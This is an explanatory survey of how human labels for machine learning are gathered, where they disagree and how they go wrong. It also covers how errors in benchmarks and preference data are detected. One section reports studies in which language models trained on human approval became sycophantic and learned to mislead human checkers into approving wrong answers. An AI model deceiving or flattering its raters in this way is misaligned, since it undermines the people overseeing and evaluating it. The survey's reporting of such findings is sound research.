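Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with the ratings that 173 people gave to 571 posts. On the anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot. But the result illustrates how a filter can match some people's judgement better than others' without anyone intending it.

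### An effect that disappeared on reanalysis

The POPQUORN dataset seemed to show clear differences in ratings by race and age. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian participants, Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points higher and Hispanic participants 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ between men and women.

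This analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. One strict person's 50 ratings therefore counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's race and age group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each labeller, and every significant difference disappeared.

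The estimates hardly changed. The figure for Black participants went from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of half a point. With only 262 people, the study was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The main result of Sap and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses one average per person.

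Maurer and colleagues also analysed three other datasets of harmful language and found that differences between groups often depended on what the comment said. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another dataset, women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. A group can therefore have the same average as everyone else and still differ on the comments aimed at it, as in the example of the ten labellers. Not all of these patterns are stable. When the team split one dataset's labellers into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

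Other recent results are just as mixed. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found small but reliable associations between the labels given to election-related posts and the labellers' education and place of residence, at about 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that labellers' gender and age made no significant difference to whether they called a tweet sexist, but the odds that a Black labeller would do so were 5.5 times those for a white labeller. The content of the tweet still mattered more than who labelled it.

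### Why a demographic form is a poor guide to a person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a labeller's background predicts their labels. They trained a language model on about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people, covering five tasks such as rating politeness and offensiveness. They gave the model either the text alone, the text with the labeller's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an identification number for the labeller.

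Demographic details about the labellers slightly improved the model's predictions of their labels, and each labeller's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. Neither helped for people whose labels were not in the training data. The model had learned how particular people label but very little about how demographic groups do. The small gain from demographics came mainly from people whose unique combination of characteristics let the model recognise them individually.

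A labeller's background may also influence a label only if the labeller thinks about it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. They recruited half for direct experience of the subject, but the two halves' harm ratings did not differ significantly. Some participants in each half first briefly discussed their own experience with a language model, and could reread a summary while they worked. These participants gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%.

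Labellers may simply have taken the conversation as a hint that the researchers wanted higher ratings. Munir and colleagues point out that disagreement also increased, which would be unexpected if everyone had followed the same hint. They wrote the posts specifically to make experience affect how people read them, so the effect on ordinary comments is probably smaller.

### One output per labeller

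If individuals differ more reliably than groups, a model can learn each labeller's judgements separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with a network that needs only the texts, the individual labels and an anonymous number for each labeller:

1. Shared layers turn the text into a list of numbers.
2. A small separate output layer for each labeller predicts that person's label.
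3. Training adds up the losses for the people who labelled the text and ignores the other outputs.
4. For a new text, the model predicts everyone's label and takes a majority vote.

The team tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 labellers. The model's F1 score for predicting the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each labeller took 158 minutes and scored only 53.5, because some of the models had too few examples to learn from.

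The spread of the predicted votes also matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

The method does worse when people have labelled few examples. On a dataset of emotions with 82 labellers, it scored below the ordinary model for four of six emotions. Some people had labelled fewer than 100 texts, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method did better on four of the six, though the ranges of the scores still mostly overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to give the same labels and learns one output per group. This did better than both majority labels and one model per person.

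### Jury learning: choosing whose judgement counts

Predicting every labeller's answer still leaves open whose answers should count. The majority vote in Davani and colleagues' method gives each labeller in the dataset one vote, so people who are rare in the dataset still lose. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide. Their system needs individual labels and background information about each labeller, and works as follows:

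1. The developer describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, or four seats for people from the group a comment targets.
2. The system fills the seats at random with labellers who fit the description.
3. A network predicts how each juror would rate the comment, using the text, the juror's groups and the juror's own past labels.
4. The system averages the 12 ratings.
5. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, along with how often juries reached a different decision.

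The developer can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and members of the targeted group would rate it 2.5 while everyone else would rate it 0. A 12-person jury with four members of the group averages 0.83 and lets the comment through. Replacing one of the others with a fifth member of the group raises the average to 1.04, and the filter flags the comment.

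Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.90 for an ordinary model that made one prediction for everyone. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the dataset. Using these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments.

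The median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but not against errors that affect most of them. Most people in the dataset had labelled only about 20 comments, so the network has to infer the rest of their views from those of similar people, and it may make their views too alike. The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that even the gain from group information could come partly from recognising individuals. Jurors also have to come from the dataset. If it contains hardly anyone from the targeted group, the system will not fill the seats until the developer recruits more people.

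### NUTMEG: careless labels and group differences

Both methods above learn from every label, including those from people who click at random. Older methods for removing careless labels assume that each example has one correct answer, so they may treat a minority that consistently disagrees as careless. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead assumes one correct answer for each group of labellers.

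NUTMEG needs each person's labels and group. It assumes that a careful labeller always gives the group's answer, while a careless one follows some personal habit, such as always clicking "acceptable". The probability that person $j$ from group $k$ gives example $i$ the label $a$ is then

$$P(a) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the group's answer, $\theta_j$ is how often the person is careful, and $\xi_j(a)$ is how often the person picks $a$ when careless. The method estimates all three together by searching for the values that best explain all the labels.

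If every labeller is careful 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of two labels at random, each gives their group's answer 95% of the time. One objection then multiplies the odds that the group's answer is "unacceptable" by 19. Four objections from the same group multiply those odds by about 130,000, so NUTMEG would keep the four objections in the opening example as that group's answer.

In simulations with 150 labellers, a fifth of them from a minority, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers even when the groups often disagreed, while the older methods missed more of them as disagreement grew. Its estimates of how careful each labeller was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has one correct answer for everyone.

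Recovering a minority's answers takes many more labels per example when the minority is small. When it made up 30% of labellers, five labels per example were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 were too few. Recruiting more people from the group would be cheaper than paying for more labels from everyone.

Ivey and colleagues also trained models on POPQUORN labels that NUTMEG had cleaned. For politeness, these models predicted each group's answers better than models trained on majority labels or on all the individual labels. For offensiveness, the difference was not significant. This fits Maurer and colleagues' finding that group differences in offensiveness ratings are weak after accounting for how strict each rater is.

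NUTMEG's main weakness is that it assumes everyone in a group agrees. If a member of the targeted group sincerely finds the comment harmless, NUTMEG treats that answer as a sign of carelessness. It therefore keeps the majority from outvoting a minority group, but members who disagree with the rest of their own group can still be outvoted.

### Disagreement over which answer is better

People also disagree when they compare answers from language models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. In the rest, people may have given different weight to accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone.

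Most major public preference datasets don't show disagreement between labellers, because they have one labeller per example or publish only the combined result. HelpSteer2 originally published averages and later added the individual ratings.

The loss of information affects the reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the usual formula, a reward model trained on all the votes should score A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If it is trained only on the majority's choice, the gap keeps widening during training, as with any hard label. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on combined labels rewarded decisive choices about equally whether or not people had agreed.

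Keeping the votes corrects the score but doesn't determine how the language model should respond. If it always produces the answer with the higher score, it will produce A whether the gap is 0.41 or 4, and 40% of people will get the answer they like less. Serving both groups would require matching the answer to the kind of user, giving both answers, or getting the user's preference first.

### One standard or several

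The strongest practical reason for one agreed standard is that a comment filter has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Written rules also let users know what to expect and give them grounds for appeal. They make labelling errors easier to find, since a label that contradicts the rules is wrong no matter who gave it. Majority votes lack this consistency. Davani and colleagues note that two comments with the same insulting phrase can get opposite labels just because different people judged them.

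A single standard can also protect a minority better than a vote. If a rule says that a certain slur is always hateful, the label does not depend on how many of the labellers belong to the group it targets. Some sincere disagreement is also prejudice. In the study by Sap and colleagues, the people who scored highest on racist beliefs saw the least harm in anti-Black posts, and a soft label would count their votes the same as anyone else's.

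The argument for keeping disagreement is that somebody has to write the standard, and without the individual labels nobody can check whom it fails. Xu and colleagues also argue that preserving different views is valuable in itself, even when it doesn't improve a model. For decisions that need one outcome, they point to courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

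Testing only on examples with a clear answer can also mislead developers about which model is best. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) used 300 German TikTok posts. People mostly agreed on whether a post was political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). On the political question, the largest models were best or tied for best. On intolerance, medium-sized models from both families tested came closer to the spread of human answers.

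A developer can combine these positions by storing every label with an anonymous number for the labeller and applying one written rule for the filter's decisions. If the rule turns out to fail some group, the developer can change it without paying for new labels. Discarding the individual labels would save almost nothing, and the developer couldn't recover them later.

### Pay, harmful material and influence over the task

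Academic studies usually report what they paid. POPQUORN's labellers earned $12 an hour and took a median of 13 minutes to label 50 comments, which works out at about five cents per comment. Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour in 2026. By contrast, some lawyers now earn $400 an hour for training models. Companies disclose much less. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that, after 2022, developers of major language models almost entirely stopped reporting who their labellers were or how they trained them.

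People who label abuse have to read it, and Sap and colleagues note that moderation work can cause serious psychological harm. Pei and Jurgens warned participants about offensive content and asked for their consent before showing any. Recruiting more people from targeted groups makes the labels more representative, but it also means paying people to read abuse aimed at their own groups. Asking them to recall their own experiences first, as Munir and colleagues did, could make reading it harder. Recording labellers' race, religion or sexuality also puts their privacy at risk, so they should be free to decline to answer, as they were in POPQUORN.

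Labellers seldom have a say in the instructions, and the way the work is organised can discourage them from using their own judgement. Munir and colleagues argue that guidelines that demand consistency, combined with the economics of crowd work, lead people to apply a rule quickly and treat their own experience as a bias to suppress. Their study, like many others, accepted only workers whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work. A worker who expects a client to reject unusual answers has good reason to guess what the majority will say, and the developer would learn very little about what people think from the resulting agreement.

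## How human labels go wrong and how the errors are found

Labellers can disagree sincerely, but they also give labels that they would reject on a second look. A label error has an invalid reason, such as a slip, a misread instruction or a gap in knowledge, and each kind of error needs a different remedy. Some kinds affect every labeller at once, so collecting more votes does not help.

### Slips, gaps in knowledge and difficult examples

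Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. They describe the tendency of person $i$ to label example $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ stands for the example's true label, $\beta_j$ for its difficulty, $\rho_i$ for the person's lasting knowledge and habits, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for passing circumstances such as tiredness or distraction. An S-shaped curve turns the sum into a probability.

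To estimate the parts, the team used 500 natural language inference examples that four people had labelled, explaining each label in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. A typical labeller rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels. These rejections are the study's closest measure of slips, though some may be changes of mind. Because there were only four labellers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 21%. Chew and colleagues list fatigue as a likely cause of such errors but did not include time on task in their analysis, so they can't determine how much fatigue contributes.

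The four people also differed in how often they rejected their own labels. A labeller one standard deviation above the average had 3.3 times the average labeller's odds of rejecting their own label.

Gaps in knowledge are easiest to find when a label is a program that someone can run. A text-to-SQL benchmark pairs a plain-language question with a query in SQL, a database language, that should fetch the answer. Jin and Zhu (2026) checked two of these benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. About 58% of the flawed examples in each involved a misunderstanding of the database. Others came from gaps in general knowledge. One BIRD label treated "K-12", the American term for schooling from kindergarten onwards, as grades 1 to 12. Another left out Formula 1 drivers listed as "+1 Lap", although they had finished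 the race. Some errors were simple slips, such as a query that swapped latitude and longitude.

Difficult examples had the largest measured effect in the study by Chew and colleagues. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous examples, which raises the probability from about 6% to about 35%. This result is partly circular, because the team used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous examples. People were also less likely to reject their own labels on these examples, so much of what counts as error against a consensus is the sincere disagreement described in the previous section.

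### Errors that the task creates

The analysis by Chew and colleagues leaves out instructions and working conditions. Mistakes from these sources can affect every labeller, as happened when Jigsaw confused "and" with "or" in its definition of toxicity.

Unclear questions are common even in benchmarks written by specialists. Of the 263 flawed examples that Jin and Zhu found in BIRD, 78 had questions that could reasonably be read in several ways. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. It does not specify the year or whether the answer should be a name or an identification number, so whoever writes the query has to guess.

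The available classes can also fit an image badly. ImageNet allows one label per image, so a labeller who sees a desk with a keyboard and a mouse has to leave something out. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five crowd workers check each of 5,440 ImageNet images whose labels looked suspicious. For 2,916 images, most of the five did not support the existing label. In only 1,428 of these cases, a majority agreed on the one replacement offered. A majority saw both classes in 597 images and neither class in 293, and there was no majority on the other 598.

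Labellers may also accept a label because a model suggested it, an effect known as anchoring. In the same study, workers saw the existing label and a model's alternative, and could also answer "both" or "neither". Crowd workers chose the model's suggestion over the existing label for 24.7% of a sample of images, and experts for 17.7%. Experts chose "neither" more often (10.6% against 6.4%). Anchoring would explain this pattern, but so would the experts' greater knowledge, since they looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five.

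Some workers paste in a chatbot's answer instead of judging the examples themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46% of the crowd workers on one task, summarising medical abstracts, had used a language model. Workers may be less tempted to do this when labelling, because choosing a label takes less effort than writing a summary, but a pasted label is harder to detect because it has no writing style.

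### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues examined ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimums, because people checked only examples that an automatic method had flagged. When experts also reviewed unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems in 16% of them, which raises the estimate for ImageNet from about 6% to nearly 20%.

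Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a lower estimate of 11.1% for the share of ImageNet's labels that are wrong, based on a new relabelling in which people drew a box around every noticeable object. Most of the gap comes from how an error is defined. Guo counts a label as right if its object appears anywhere in the image, whereas Northcutt and colleagues' 20% includes images that show both candidate classes. Without those images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

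Audits also contain errors. An older relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, gives an error rate of 15.7% for ImageNet labels. The older and newer relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. The 14% on which they disagree is larger than the share of labels that are wrong according to the newer one.

Benchmark labels have usually passed some checks. To study unchecked labels, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had crowd workers relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, creating a collection known as CIFAR-N. Workers earned a base rate of three cents for ten CIFAR-10 images, and the team rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. The team treated the official labels as correct.

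| Labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one worker | about 18% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% |

Three votes halved the error rate, but would have reduced it further if workers had made mistakes independently. At least two of the three would then have been wrong on only about 8.3% of images, and some of those images would still have got the right label by chance. The observed error rate was 9.0%, so workers tended to make mistakes on the same images. In CIFAR-100, for example, about 20% of snakes and worms got each other's label.

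### Errors in tests for language models

One might expect the newest tests to be cleaner, since experts write many of them. Several recent audits found the opposite.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets and cites a 2025 estimate for MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

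| Test | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% of questions with errors |
| 15 Arabic test sets | 5.3% of items removed (from 0.6% to 18.2% per set) |
| FrontierMath | 42% of problems corrected or removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.7% revised, 27.6% uncertain, 26.7% verified unchanged |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% of examples flawed |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% of examples flawed |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the definitions of an error differ. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as errors, although leaving out every BIRD example with one would still leave at least 37% flawed. The defects in Humanity's Last Exam include missing conditions and faulty notation as well as wrong answers.

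An early estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, even when specialists have written and vetted every problem, as they did for FrontierMath. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous. In October 2025, its article *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2%. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The 2025 article had allowed for an error rate of 10% when it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. Some of those problems may have been unsolved only because the answer key was wrong.

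Difficult tests are especially exposed because their makers often keep the questions that current models fail. A model fails a question when it is hard, but also when the official answer is wrong. Guo measured this with 66 image classifiers. All of them got 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images wrong, and 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. The relation is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

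where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ is the share of images that survive the filter, $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. With $\theta$ at 61% and $f$ at 3.8%, $c$ comes to about 21%. The same figures imply that fewer than 2% of correctly labelled images survived. Only 11% of the survivors were what the maker of a difficult test wants, a correctly labelled picture of one object that no model could name.

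Active learning and adversarial data collection also favour examples that a model finds difficult, so they can gather label errors in the same way. Having people check the selected examples seems to help. For ImageNet-A, a test set of images that a classifier had misclassified, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. Blind relabelling by one person gave an estimated error rate of 10%, no higher than ImageNet's.

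### When errors change a ranking

A test can still rank models correctly when some of its official answers are wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the official answers is wrong and no model matches a wrong one. A model with true accuracy $a$ then scores $(1-e)a$. If 10% of the answers are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 81% and 72%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The order can change when some models match the wrong answers more often than others.

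Jin and Zhu found errors in 48 of 100 random examples from BIRD. They corrected these examples and tested 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample.

| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 cases, correcting only the official query changed its score from wrong to right, and in five of these the human labeller had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost marks on two of the same questions because it had made the same mistake as the labeller. With 100 examples, a handful of answers can move a system several places, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But the sample's rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, while its uncorrected ranking had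 a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full, uncorrected set. The sample was fairly typical, so its small size alone is unlikely to explain the change in rankings.

Other corrections changed the rankings much less. When Guo corrected the answers for about half of ImageNet-Hard, where nearly a third of the images had no correct label, the top ten models moved by at most two places. Zhai and colleagues found that eight language models gained 7 to 10 points on the revised Humanity's Last Exam. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed two public leaderboards for coding agents without the flagged tasks, and some models moved up and others down. One flagged task rejected one of two valid ways of storing a file.

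Northcutt and colleagues found both patterns in ImageNet. Over the whole test set, correcting errors left the ranking of 34 models almost unchanged. On the images whose labels people had corrected, however, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test if such images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%. At the crossing point, one model's lead on ordinary images, $d_B$, exactly offsets the other's lead on corrected images, $d_C$:

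$$(1-N)\,d_B = N\,d_C$$

With $N$ at 9%, ResNet-18's lead on the corrected images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. Part of the reversal may also come from how they built the corrected set. They used a ResNet-50 to pick out suspicious images and propose new labels, and counted an image as corrected only if people accepted the proposed label. This method would favour models similar to ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second.

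### Random noise and systematic error in training

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that noise averages out over many training examples, whereas a test treats each label as the truth. The averaging works as long as the errors have no pattern. Suppose labellers are wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and spread their mistakes evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. The average training target is then

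$$1-\varepsilon \text{ for the true class,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} \text{ for each of the others}$$

If there are ten classes and 18% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, the average label gives the true class 0.82 and each of the others 0.02. A network that learns these averages will still choose the right class, but with too little confidence.

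Random errors still make the difference between two classes look smaller. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the difference shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its true size, so measuring it equally well takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or about 2.4 times as many at 18% errors. A large network may also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

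Labelling errors affect rare classes most. If 1% of comments are hateful and labellers mislabel 2% of all comments at random, about two thirds of the comments labelled hateful will be harmless.

Systematic errors do not average out. In CIFAR-100N, the CIFAR-100 part of CIFAR-N, images of shrews, pine trees and streetcars each got one particular wrong label more often than the right one. A network that fits these labels perfectly will mislabel a typical shrew, and more labels from the same kind of worker will only make it more confident in the mistake. Wei and colleagues also found that human errors depend on the individual image as well as on its class. Many methods for training on noisy labels assume simpler patterns, and in the paper's experiments their results differed consistently between artificial and human noise.

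### Raters who reward confidence and agreement

People who compare answers from a language model can make systematic errors too. Xu and colleagues note that people choosing between two answers tend to favour the more assertive one. Land and Bikel cite several studies in which people gave too little weight to facts and too much to surface features.

Suppose an accurate answer deserves a score 1 point higher than a confident but wrong one, and raters unknowingly add 1.5 points for confidence. Under the preference formula given earlier, they will choose the wrong answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. A reward model trained on their choices will learn the confidence bonus too, and hiring more raters with the same bias will only make the model's estimate of that bonus more precise.

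People who label answers can also be swayed by agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a public set of human preferences, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered their view to a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people check the models' answers under time pressure. People approved more wrong answers from the models after training than before, although the models had become no better at the tasks.

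Reward models show traces of such a bias. Land and Bikel compared six of them with more than 100 other models. Relative to their own average, the reward models did better on tests of preference and worse on tests of facts and mathematics, although the differences were modest. One reward model's choices matched 78% of the labels that the study had identified as wrong, while the others' matched 38%. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the tests or tuned it to them.

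Preference tests can then reward the same bias. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, for label errors, and one language model confirmed 191. In 73 to 83% of these cases, three trained models preferred the response that the human label had rejected, and were marked wrong. However, only 118 of the 191 labels were judged wrong by at least two of three judging models, and only 38 by all three.

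### Agreement corrected for chance

The usual first check is to have several people label the same examples and measure how often they agree. The raw figure can mislead when one class is rare. If two labellers each call 5% of comments hostile at random, they will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the comments. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

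Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of examples that the two labellers assign to class $k$. If these labellers agree on 93% of comments, kappa is $(0.93-0.905)/(1-0.905)$, or about 0.26. If they used both classes equally often, the same 93% would give 0.86. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered scales, on which confusing 1 with 2 is a smaller disagreement than confusing 1 with 5.

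Low agreement between annotators does not reveal its cause, which could be carelessness, vague instructions or sincere differences. Even when agreement is high, the labels can be wrong, as when two annotators both think that K-12 leaves out kindergarten. For BIRD, people labelled each example independently, and experts then reviewed the results.

### Dawid-Skene: weighing votes by reliability

A majority vote treats all labellers alike. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is and weights the votes accordingly. Suppose one labeller who is right 90% of the time calls a comment hostile, and two who are right 60% of the time disagree. If hostile and harmless are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the comment is hostile are

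$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The probability is therefore 0.8, although the majority voted the other way.

Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, so the method estimates them from the labels alone:

1. Take the share of votes for each class as a first guess at each example's true label.
2. For each labeller, estimate how often they give each label when the true class is hostile, and how often when it is harmless.
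3. Use these rates to recompute the probability of each class for every example, as in the calculation above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Keeping separate rates for each class makes it possible to identify a labeller who reliably spots hostile comments but also flags many harmless ones. The method needs a fair number of labels from each person and does not account for the difficulty of individual examples. A later method, GLAD, also estimates difficulty.

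The method's main weakness is the assumption that labellers err independently. If three people who are each right 70% of the time give the same label, the calculated probability that they are right is 93%. If all three pasted the same chatbot's answer, the correct figure is still 70%. If four out of five labellers share a misconception, the method will probably rate the fifth as unreliable and give less weight to that person's other labels too.

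### Confident learning: checking labels against a model

Many datasets keep only one label per example, so there are no votes to compare. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, check each label against a model's prediction instead:

1. Split the data into parts and, for each part, train a model on the others. Every example then gets probabilities from a model that has not seen its label.
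2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ for examples labelled $j$.
3. For each example, list the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these.
4. If that class differs from the label, count the example as a likely error.

The threshold is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

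where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 0.70 for "hostile" and 0.95 for "harmless". A comment labelled harmless to which the model gives a 0.75 probability of being hostile counts as a likely error. A comment labelled hostile with a 0.90 probability of being harmless does not, because 0.90 is below what the model usually gives to harmless comments.

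The counts also show which classes people confuse. The method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", a broader class. Removing likely errors before training made a ResNet moderately more accurate.

Northcutt and colleagues used this method to survey ten test sets, and people confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged examples on average. For CIFAR-10, they confirmed errors in only 54 of 275. Checking only the flagged examples is far more efficient than checking everything, but it misses most of the errors. By the experts' count, 41% of the flagged ImageNet images had problems, compared with 16% of the others. Because about nine in ten images were never flagged, the unflagged images contained roughly three quarters of all the problems.

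Confident learning assumes that errors depend only on an example's true class, which is not the case for the CIFAR-N labels. It also tends to miss the errors that do most harm in training. If labellers consistently mislabel shrews, the model learns to make the same mistake, so its prediction matches the label and the error is not flagged. This may be why Zhang and Evans's automatic search for label errors, which used this method, did not match people's judgements.

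### Checking labels against many models

Land and Bikel use a panel of 114 models that did not train on the benchmark for this purpose. On a sound question, stronger models match the official answer more often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the official answer is probably wrong. Their score compares two explanations of the results, one in which a perfect model would always match the answer and one in which it never would:

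$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the official answer, and $\ell$ measures how well each explanation fits. A positive score is a warning.

Across seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were judged to have wrong labels. In one, the official "better" answer advised that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets. The judge was a language model that combined the judgements of several others, so a mistake common to strong models could count as a correct detection. Models can also miss errors a person would notice. In ImageNet-A, two models used as judges found errors in 4% of the labels, while Guo's human labeller found them in 10%.

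### Gold questions

Projects can test labellers by mixing in gold questions, whose answers the project already knows. A short test separates good labellers from poor ones only roughly. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, but someone who is right 60% of the time still passes 17% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, those pass rates become 96% and 5%, but the test takes twice as much paid time.

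Gold questions are best at catching workers who click at random. If they are all easy, they provide little information about how workers label difficult examples. Workers who recognise them can also take care on those questions alone. An ambiguous gold question penalises workers for defensible answers, and if whoever wrote the question misunderstands K-12, a labeller who understands it better is marked wrong.

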